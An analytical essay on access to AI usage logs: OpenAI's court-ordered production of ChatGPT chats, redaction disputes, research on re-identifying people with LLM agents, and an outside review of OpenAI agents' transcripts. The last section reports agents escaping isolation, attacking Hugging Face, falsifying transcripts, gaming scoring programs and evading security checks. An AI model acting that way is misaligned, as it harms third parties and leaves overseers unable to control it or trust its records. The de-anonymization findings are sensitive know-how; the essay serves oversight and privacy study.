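OpenAI answered that Anthropic had offered to do this. The parties in *Concord* had argued about other matters, so the judge, Susan van Keulen, never had to decide whether a company can be forced to hand over millions of irrelevant chats. According to OpenAI, the newspapers did not dispute this and stopped relying on the case.

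The records also differed. Each of Anthropic's was a prompt-output pair (one question and its answer), while each of OpenAI's was a whole conversation, which can contain many pairs. One question about asthma medicine reveals little about the person who asked it, but over an hour the same person might also mention a child's age, a school and a dispute with a landlord, which together reveal much more. Twenty million conversations may therefore expose far more than four times as much as 5 million pairs. OpenAI was right that *Concord* offered little support for the order.

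### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while its appeal to Stein was still pending. OpenAI says it used tight access controls to stop The Times from copying or printing conversations that were not directly relevant. The arrangement therefore resembled the locked room for inspecting training data more than an ordinary handover of documents.

The text was in poor condition. OpenAI had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing on 15 January 2026, Wang put the number of logs at 15.4 million, which gives an average of

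$$\frac{19{,}000{,}000{,}000}{15{,}400{,}000} \approx 1{,}230$$

redactions per log. Even spread over the full 20 million, the average would be 950. If a conversation ran to 5,000 words and each redaction hid one word, about a quarter of the text would be missing. Wang called the number "mind boggling". She said that OpenAI had taken its usual tool and added layers of redaction until the data were "unusable", after months of fighting over whether to provide them at all.

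OpenAI described its redactions as "intentionally robust" and had given some warning of them. In a footnote to its November letter to Wang, it said its original process assumed the parties would narrow the logs before anyone received them. OpenAI said it would strengthen the de-identification if she ordered the whole sample, which would take about two more weeks. Wang could have asked then what the stronger process would remove. OpenAI could have tested it on a few thousand conversations and shown both sides the result.

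Heavy masking especially hampers a search for copied news articles, because they are full of names, places and dates. Suppose ChatGPT copied a report about a mayor's speech word for word, and the tool then masked the mayor's name, the city and the day. A program looking for a run of thirty identical words would miss the copy if a mask appeared every fifteen words.

OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, late in the period for gathering evidence. According to News Plaintiffs, it still masked many of their names and web domains, which made their searches harder. OpenAI could easily have exempted these from masking, since a newspaper's web address doesn't identify a private person. It could also have run the same tool over the newspapers' articles, so that the masks fell in roughly the same places in both texts. Another option was to search the original conversations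 and mask only the results.

Under the Five Safes, such a tightly controlled setting could have justified lighter masking. OpenAI instead masked the conversations so heavily that the inspectors could not do their work. The masking still left some private matters visible, because a conversation can be intimate without containing a name. Researchers have separately tested how easily someone could identify the users.

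### A further 88 million conversations

The newspapers learned more about OpenAI's other collections when they questioned Monaco in late January 2026. A few days later, they asked the court for 78 million conversations that staff on Project Giraffe had collected. According to the newspapers, OpenAI had assembled and de-identified this set by June 2023, before any of them sued.

OpenAI resisted, saying that the conversations were copies drawn from the same archive as the 20 million and that the set was incomplete and unrepresentative. It also objected to the work involved so close to the deadline for evidence.

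On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs, made up of the 78 million and a second set of 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block reproduction of protected books and articles. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as anonymous and "recently discovered". The parties were to discuss protections for users in a confidential settlement conference, so users had no say in the arrangements and no public account of what they were.

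The older conversations were useful because any copying should be easier to find without the filter. But OpenAI was probably right that they could not show how often ChatGPT copied articles overall. A collection assembled for an internal project is not a random sample, and conversations from before June 2023 do not cover the following year and a half. According to the newspapers, neither set contained records of articles that ChatGPT had retrieved from the web.

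OpenAI said in May that the 78 million had been on the training-data machine since April 2025, which also undermines its privacy argument. If the statement is correct, the company was objecting on privacy grounds to the release of records it had already put within the inspectors' reach. A host can't properly protect personal records if it doesn't know which ones it has made available.

### Missing and replaced conversations

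Lidgett (2026) reported in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL* that in January the newspapers were already seeking sanctions over the logs. Wang put off a decision in March. The motion of 9 July 2026 sets out the accusations in full, but they remain unproven.

The newspapers say OpenAI deleted billions of consumer conversations after The Times sued in December 2023, along with nearly all the logs from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. They also say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable. Compression is the weaker complaint, because OpenAI later decompressed 20 million conversations for the sample. The newspapers say OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot restore the deleted conversations.

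The most serious allegation is that deletions continued after Wang's order of May 2025. The newspapers say that Monaco's testimony, much of it blacked out in the public copy, shows OpenAI considered how to comply, decided it would be difficult and took no steps. Wang said in February 2026 that there was an ongoing issue about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". A company has to obey such an order while it is in force, even if it has good privacy reasons to oppose it.

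The alleged deletions also affected the sample. According to the newspapers, more than a million of the conversations they had selected, about 5% of the sample, disappeared before delivery, and OpenAI replaced them with others. It then replaced a second batch because of what it called a processing error.

The motion gives inconsistent figures for the second batch. In one place it gives the number as 731,402, or about 3.7% of 20 million, citing an email from OpenAI's lawyers. Elsewhere it describes the second batch as "another 5%" and says that OpenAI inserted more than two million conversations of its own choosing. Using the exact figure, the two batches total a little over 1.7 million, or nearly 9%. The exact figure seems more reliable because it comes from OpenAI's lawyers, and the higher one may result from rounding.

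The newspapers argue that the replacements made the sample less useful for one of their main claims, because it contains too few conversations that use retrieval-augmented generation. In this process, ChatGPT retrieves an article from the web and uses it to write an answer. The sample is still their main evidence about this use of their work, because the older sets contain no such conversations.

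The newspapers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose, and to treat it as established that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying. They also want the judge to tell the jury about the deletions, and OpenAI to pay some of their costs. Under their proposal, they could still use individual conversations from the sample to show how ChatGPT works. These positions can be consistent because a single conversation can prove that something happened even when the sample is too distorted to show how often.

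In its August reply, OpenAI also defended the scale of its production, which MLex quotes it as calling one of the largest and most complex productions of evidence in American litigation. But the complaint is about missing records, and a large production can still be missing some. OpenAI's argument about routine practices, which Mealey's reported, is stronger. As of early December 2026, the motion still appears to be undecided.

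### What the searches found

In September 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had searched the 20 million conversations for the newspapers' works and found 24 instances of verbatim copying, or about one per 830,000 conversations (0.00012%). OpenAI says the newspapers' experts found similarly low rates, including 0.00011% for The Times and the Daily News papers. The longest verbatim passages it cites are 29 and 43 words.

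The experts do not all seem to have counted the same way. OpenAI gives a rate of 0.000002% for The Intercept, another plaintiff, which would be less than half a conversation in a sample of 20 million. So The Intercept's expert must have used a larger set of conversations or counted smaller units, such as individual answers.

These figures are fairly good evidence that ChatGPT seldom repeated the newspapers' articles word for word in the conversations the experts searched. They are much weaker evidence about copying in general, because a close paraphrase would not count as verbatim and the sample did not include temporary or deleted chats. If the archive held 20 billion conversations and the sample were representative, the same low rate would still mean about 24,000 verbatim copies.

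OpenAI's use of the figure also supports Wang's ruling on relevance. In 2025 the company argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had no particular relevance to the dispute. A year later, its claim that copying was extremely rare depended on counting those same conversations. OpenAI could have counted them without letting the newspapers' lawyers read any, but the newspapers would then have had to trust the figure of 24 without being able to check it.

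OpenAI repeated the figure on 23 October in a brief asking Stein to reject the newspapers' request for a ruling before trial, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the court grants the sanctions the newspapers want, OpenAI will no longer be able to use the figure.

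## Naming people in conversations whose names were removed

When Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the ChatGPT sample, she counted de-identification as one of the protections for users. Companies relied on it long before chatbots existed, and two data releases from 2006 show how it can fail.

### AOL and Netflix

In August 2006 AOL, an American internet provider, published three months of its customers' web searches on its research website. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) gives the total as 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts. AOL had replaced each account name with a number and, according to TeachPrivacy, thought this was enough. But the same number appeared beside every query from an account, so anyone could read one customer's searches in order.

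In the search data AOL released, user 4417749 had looked for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", several people called Arnold, and homes sold in one subdivision. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes the New York Times report that traced these searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn who often looked up her friends' illnesses. AOL took the data down and apologised, according to iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records*, but researchers were still using the data twenty years later.

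AOL could have unlinked each customer's searches by giving every query its own number, but then nobody could have studied how a person's searches develop. A company that holds chatbot logs is even less able to separate records this way, because a conversation makes little sense once its messages are separated.

In October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The records contained only subscriber numbers, films, ratings and dates, with no names or text. Netflix assured contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their own records.

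*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that removing names from Netflix subscribers' movie ratings did not make the records anonymous. Eight ratings with dates accurate to within two weeks were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. For 68%, two ratings were enough if the dates were accurate to within three days.

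The reason is that the data are sparse. There are thousands of films and each subscriber has rated a small share of them, so hardly any two lists look alike. Most subscribers' lists had an overlap (J, as in the search for copied articles) of less than 0.5 with everybody else's. Picking one record out of 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, since

$$\log_2 480{,}189 \approx 18.9$$

Two dated ratings reduced this to around 3 bits, which is like choosing among eight people.

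Putting a name to a sparse record still requires an outside source. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users with Netflix records and found two users who each very clearly matched a record. They could then read ratings that those two people had never made public, including some that hinted at their politics and religion. The sample was too small to show how many Netflix subscribers this method could identify.

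Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated both cases with AI agents in place of the specialists and reporters who did the original work. Given two deliberately blurred ratings, GPT-5 picked the right subscriber out of 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. For AOL, the researchers chose 40 search histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent named ten people whose identities they could confirm from public records. Because they picked promising histories, that one-in-four rate can't be applied to AOL's customers as a whole.

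### The interviews Anthropic published

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details. Tianshi Li, a researcher at Northeastern University, wrote to the company the next day to say that some participants were identifiable.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that scientists discussed published work in 24 of the 125 interviews with them. Li matched six of the 24 to specific publications using a commercially available AI model with web search. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, but a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the scientist's identity to a shortlist. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

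The scientists had reason to mind being identified, because some had criticised their colleagues or doubted their own technical skills, and some had described uses of AI that a journal or employer might forbid.

Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the transcripts and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It edited the dataset's description to make the consent clearer but, as of 8 January, had done nothing more. Li points out that the interviewer had told participants in another part of the study that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Anthropic described its redaction accurately, but I doubt many participants would have understood it that way.

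Two later studies used the same transcripts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent named nine correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the other 22. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This rate is probably lower than the one for scientists because most other workers don't publish what they do. None of these researchers had a list of the true names, so they judged each match by how well the details fitted.

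### Precision, recall and cost

To measure accuracy properly, researchers need people whose names they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of what each person had written. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly abstained on the rest. Recall is the share of all the people it found, and precision is the share of its answers that were right:

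$$\text{recall} = \frac{226}{338} \approx 67\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{226}{226+25} \approx 90\%$$

Each profile cost between one and four dollars.

A larger test matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the method tuned so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the people. A version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Having more candidate accounts gave people little protection. As the number of accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people the method found, with 90% of its answers right, fell from 68.3% to 55.2%.

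The amount a person had written mattered far more. In a test on Reddit film discussions, Lermen and colleagues split each user's posts into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more. This supports OpenAI's argument that a whole conversation exposes more than a single question and answer.

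Lermen and colleagues concede that people who link a forum account to their real name are probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. A ChatGPT user who has never posted publicly may have left nothing to match their chats against. Recall on ordinary chat logs is therefore likely to be lower than the reported figures.

### What people tell a chatbot

Chat logs can be more intimate than interviews about work. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from people who shared them in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Its curators removed personal details with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for names, email addresses and similar information.

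In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues checked a sample of 5,000 conversations. A second tool still detected personal information in over 70% of the queries, including a real passport number. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive subject that such tools don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. Personal details also appeared in 48% of translation requests, probably because people paste in entire letters and emails.

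The 70% figure isn't the share of users who were identifiable, because it includes names of organisations and fictional characters, and a first name alone rarely identifies anybody. WildChat's users may also have chosen the service for things they didn't want in their own ChatGPT accounts.

Ko and colleagues tested whether an agent with web access could identify people from such conversations. From 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, they selected 30 that touched on private matters, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them to the agent. It correctly named one person, which the researchers could confirm because the sessions came from their own group, with at most 12 possible users. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only narrow the search to a broad group of people. Ordinary chats thus seem harder to trace than interviews about published research, though the evidence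 is weak because the sessions all came from one small group of researchers.

### Why text is harder to protect than a table

Because a table has columns, a host can delete the names, replace each date of birth with a ten-year range, and keep making the values vaguer until every person shares theirs with at least four others. Conversations lack this structure, so an identifying fact can appear anywhere, in any wording, and the host doesn't know which facts an outsider could look up. Conversations are also sparse, as the Netflix ratings were, because people can mention countless facts and hardly any two people mention the same ones.

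Suppose a tenant writes this to a chatbot:

> I'm Ana Reyes. Harlow Lettings has given us until 30 April to leave 14 Mill Lane in Ludlow, a month after I complained to the council about mould. My daughter has asthma and was in hospital twice this winter. I teach at her primary school and play the bassoon in the town orchestra, so we can't just move away. Can they do this?

The chatbot answers that the eviction is unlawful because she had complained. A researcher wants to know whether chatbots give tenants sound legal advice.

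Light redaction removes the names and the street address:

> I'm NAME. COMPANY has given us until 30 April to leave ADDRESS in Ludlow, a month after I complained to the council about mould. My daughter has asthma and was in hospital twice this winter. I teach at her primary school and play the bassoon in the town orchestra, so we can't just move away. Can they do this?

The researcher has lost nothing useful, but the tenant is still easy to find. Ludlow has about 10,000 people. Perhaps fifty of them teach in a primary school, and an orchestra seldom has more than two or three bassoonists. Her job and her instrument together almost certainly identify her, though neither would alone.

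Medium redaction also masks places, dates and organisations:

> I'm NAME. COMPANY has given us until DATE to leave ADDRESS in TOWN, a month after I complained to the council about mould. My daughter has asthma and was in hospital twice this winter. I teach at her primary school and play the bassoon in ORGANISATION, so we can't just move away. Can they do this?

A stranger would now struggle to identify her, but another parent at the school would recognise her at once and learn about the eviction. The researcher can no longer check the chatbot's answer properly. The word "council" suggests Britain, but tenancy laws differ between England, Scotland and Wales and change over time.

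Heavy redaction replaces the message with a summary:

> A tenant asks whether a landlord can evict them after a complaint about the condition of the home.

This could be any of thousands of people. The researcher can count it as a question about housing, but can't judge the advice or see whether the chatbot noticed that mould might be making the child's asthma worse.

For this researcher, the best version would keep the country, the dates and the complaint, and remove the bassoon, the school and the hospital. Someone studying medical advice would need the mention of asthma restored. A host can therefore redact well only if it knows the inspector's question in advance, and two inspectors with different versions could combine them to recover details that one of them leaves out. Some inspectors need the details that identify people, as the newspapers did when OpenAI's masks covered the names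 and dates in their articles.

### How well the tools work

Developers used to score redaction tools by the share of identifying details they removed. This score is misleading because a tool can remove a person's gender and home state but miss their date of birth, which narrows the search for that person far more.

Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, measured the remaining risk instead. They took realistic profiles from US census data, added invented names and contact details, and had a model use them to write texts based on medical appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations. Each of 12 tools redacted the texts, and another model then tried to recover the facts. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if a direct identifier such as a phone number survived, or if the remaining facts gave more than a one-in-five chance of identifying the right person in the US population.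 *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which adapts the test to Malaysia, links that threshold to the rule that each record should look the same as at least four others.

After redaction, an average of 44% of people remained identifiable when the text stated the facts plainly, and 69% when it put them in an unusual form, such as slang or odd formatting. When the text only hinted at the facts, redaction lowered the rate only from 32% to 28%. Microsoft's Azure tool left the fewest people identifiable but often deleted harmless text. A method that repeatedly rewrites the text and checks what a model can still infer cut the rate for plainly stated facts to 2% when the researchers told it exactly which kinds of fact to remove. With an incomplete list, the rate was 44%. The second figure is more realistic, because nobody has a complete list for real conversations. Krčo and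 colleagues deliberately chose people who were easy to single out, so these figures are better for comparing tools than for estimating the risk to an average user.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested defences on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent could trace to a person or a small group. Their method, AURA, looks for details that might identify each interviewee, replaces them with vaguer ones, and checks how much useful content is left. They measured content as pairs of facts that a model could still recover from the text, with one fact about the interviewee's background and one about what the interviewee said. The ranges for people identified cover three attacking models.

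| Method | People identified, of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier repeated-rewriting method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA is the best compromise. Losing a quarter of the content is acceptable for a study of broad themes but not for a litigant who needs exact wording. The differentially private random replacement protected everyone, but only by making the text useless.

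Wen and Li got less encouraging results with a harder test. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, and tried several defences on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. Masking names changed 0.42% of the characters in the text, and the most successful model, Kimi K3, still identified 85.3% of the people. They then trained a small model to find and remove the passages that attackers had relied on. The attackers' average accuracy across 12 model set-ups fell to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% after name masking and 75.1% with no defence. Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well, but researchers could no longer trust the interviews.

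### Publishing conversations and showing them to a few inspectors

Nearly all of these experiments measure the risk of publication, where anyone can search for a name with any tool and no deadline. That risk grows over time because models keep improving and because, as Li notes, more of the scientists will become identifiable as their papers appear. With web search, GPT-4.1 mini from April 2025 identified 42.0% of the people in Wen and Li's 143 interviews before any redaction, and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95.1%. A host that publishes conversations has to guess what models will be able to do years later.

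A few named inspectors who work in an offline review sandbox and are bound by a court order or a contract pose a much smaller danger. None of these studies tested people under such rules, but some of the findings still apply to these inspectors.

Keeping inspectors offline helps less if they can use a language model. Without web search, three of the models Wen and Li tested still named 15% to 28% of the interviewees from training data alone. Those interviewees had a public presence that most chatbot users lack, so the rate for ordinary logs should be much lower. A host that lets inspectors install their own software should still ask whether that software includes a language model.

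An inspector might also learn a name by accident. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small invented tables, one anonymous and one not, and asked an ordinary business question that required both. Claude 4.5 linked the one person who appeared in both tables in 70% to 80% of cases, without being asked to identify anyone. GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. Instructing Claude to protect privacy cut its average from 77% to 7% and slightly reduced the quality of its work. Such an instruction is worth including, but it isn't reliable. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, the model had already found the name online in 37% of the responses that withheld it.

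The ChatGPT sessions from Ko and colleagues' own group come closest to a real inspection, because they were private conversations and the people checking the result knew the possible users. An inspector who knows the user may be able to identify them without software, like the parent at the bassoonist's school. Inspectors will rarely know a user when a handful of them read a sample from millions of users. The host can reduce the risk further by requiring inspectors who recognise someone to stop reading and report it.

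The locked room and the threat of sanctions probably protect users from inspectors like these more than the redaction does. The redaction matters most if the data leak. If hackers stole the ChatGPT sample and only one conversation in 10,000 was traceable, they could still link 2,000 conversations to named people.

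## Outside researchers reading agent transcripts at OpenAI

Some usage logs record the work of AI agents with no customer involved. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. During the test, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

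OpenAI asked two outside organisations to study what the agents had done: METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did the work. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their access and its gaps in detail.

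### The terms

The researchers and OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July, and the researchers started work on the company's premises that evening. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days over three visits.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the misbehaviour. The first six resembled questions METR had published the day before as a template for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

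The agreement left out the harder parts of METR's template. The researchers were not to ask whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

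OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the agents' software repository on 26 June, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. OpenAI also said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they kept compromising OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The period therefore suits a study of the attack on Hugging Face much better than a study of how OpenAI lost control of its agents.

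METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but the researchers accepted free credits to analyse the data with OpenAI's models. They estimate the credits were worth about $400,000. Because the researchers spent them on the investigation, the credits were less of an inducement than a fee would have been, but they made the researchers depend on OpenAI for their main tool.

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information from the published report. These terms were somewhat better than those of an earlier job, in which METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open model under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its text for the company's approval. In the same month as the transcript work, METR (2025) assessed a report that Anthropic had written about its own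 models and judged the company's redactions justified on balance, whereas at OpenAI the redactions applied to the inspectors' own findings.

The researchers' main protection was a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them mention the cut, they could have changed the statement to warn readers. This safeguard is useful and takes little effort, but it covers only the conclusions the researchers were allowed to investigate.

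OpenAI used its right mostly to protect intellectual property. It removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, how long the transcripts were, and how often the agents' computers had reset. The researchers warn that they may have rounded the figures in one chart using a method they deliberately don't describe.

OpenAI also limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers had included more than 100 in a private version for the company. They paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from quotations. In one case they weren't sure enough of an excerpt's meaning to paraphrase it, so they left it out. The limit matters because the agents wrote in a clipped private shorthand that careful readers could interpret differently, and readers of the report are usually given only one interpretation.

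### What the researchers received

By the end, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw reasoning (the text a model writes while working out what to do). They also had a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers saw no sign that it had. The newspapers had received heavily masked chats, but these transcripts needed less masking because no member of the public had written them. OpenAI therefore had trade secrets to protect but little personal information. The transcripts did contain some sensitive information about outsiders, including stolen credentials and the names of accounts at other companies, but three researchers on OpenAI's premises posed little danger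 to those people.

The most important limitation was that the researchers could not prompt the model that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on, though they could read what it had written. OpenAI calls this unreleased research model its "highly-persistent internal model". The company said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible first response to a model breaking into another company, but it meant nobody could then test whether the model would behave the same way under slightly different instructions. OpenAI could have run it for the investigators on an isolated machine.

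The researchers also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They could ask for a dataset, and OpenAI decided whether to supply it. The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct in the time available. The researchers estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to check the time. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions so that they could test their estimates, which were mostly accurate to within a few minutes.

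As in a review sandbox, the data stayed with the host, and the researchers did much of their writing after they had left. This caused small problems. They describe one agent that other agents pressured to sacrifice its own task, but they couldn't confirm that it had done so because they added the story off the premises. They also failed to collect some examples before leaving. Their list of automated searches from the first visit is incomplete and mentions "some other sweeps we no longer recall". An inspector who can't go back to the data needs a log of every search that will still be available during the writing.

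### How the dataset grew

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI gave the researchers about 80 selected transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and then, late on the last day, the full copy of the board. In their first draft, on 1 August, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing.

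Two days later, the researchers sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader datasets, but offered to go ahead without them if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without them, saying that assembling everything the researchers had requested would take substantial additional time.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers learned that OpenAI staff had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Such a search is suited to finding the agents that broke in, but it can miss agents that organised or supported the work. The researchers took a random sample of messages from the board and found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

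OpenAI then collected a fuller set and invited the researchers back for 15 and 16 August. It gave them every transcript from 7 to 13 July in the relevant tests that contained the message board's address. There were 1,196, some of which the researchers already had. Wijk and colleagues believe the final data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This selection rule is also better than the earlier selection because an outsider can understand it and work out what it would miss. For example, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the rule left out all those that never found the board, so the transcripts can't show how typical the misbehaviour was.

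The extra data changed the findings substantially. The researchers had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third and last visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, and that a successor using the same name had directed much of the work. They also discovered that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though as far as the researchers could tell, the changes were small and obvious. All the charts and most of the analysis in the published report come from that visit. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the report would have relied on fewer than 300 hand-picked transcripts, and readers would have learned much less about who organised the attack.

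OpenAI deserves credit for checking the researchers' criticism, finding that it was right, and supplying better data within days. The newspapers in New York spent more than a year and a half getting their sample of chats. The terms probably helped too. The researchers were free to describe the scope of their access, so OpenAI faced a published report that they had seen only a minority of the evidence, which gave it more reason to fill the gap.

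### Reading the transcripts with AI

The three researchers had six days, and most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one. Reading all 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. In twelve searches of the full set, the model flagged passages that showed a particular behaviour, such as an agent deceiving people or considering whether to alert them. Other agents examined and summarised the flagged passages, and the researchers read selected extracts. OpenAI had to turn off filters that blocked the model from discussing cyberattacks. It also raised the model's processing limit from 40 million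 tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

Wijk and colleagues call these AI analysts "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check. The researchers say they had no time to read and use much of the output from some of the twelve searches. By the third visit, lack of time limited them at least as much as lack of data.

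GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to give accounts that favoured the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second AI analyst review the case, and its review suggested that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it.

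Using GPT-5.6 Sol to examine the evidence created a more basic conflict of interest, because the model was itself under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) calls it a paradox that investigating powerful AI may require relying on AI.

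The problem is most serious for the question about concealment, which drew much of the public interest. The investigation found that the agents often tried to fool the program that scored their test and to get past automated security checks, but that their reasoning contained only rare and weak signs of wanting to evade people. This is narrower than the claim in Common Dreams, which, reporting on an article by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, said the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. The investigation's finding is reasonable but provisional, because it comes from searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, which tends to be charitable, and the researchers say the searches could have missed stronger examples.

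The researchers think a person given the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. More days would have allowed more checking, but three people could not have read everything in any realistic amount of time. A better remedy would be to have a second, unrelated model repeat the most important searches. OpenAI would understandably refuse to send its raw transcripts to a competitor, but it could run another developer's downloadable model on its own computers. The researchers could then read the passages on which the two models disagreed.

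### How independent was it?

Wijk and colleagues write that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind. They praise OpenAI for bringing them in during its own investigation, answering their questions openly, and sharing more data when they asked.

The researchers disclose in a footnote that METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI saw several drafts, and the researchers responded to its comments by correcting errors and also changing the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

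The researchers deserve credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell how much it affected the report. Its facts may all be correct, but the wording may be gentler than the researchers would have chosen if they had nothing to lose. Publishing OpenAI's comments alongside the final text, with trade secrets removed, would have let readers judge for themselves.

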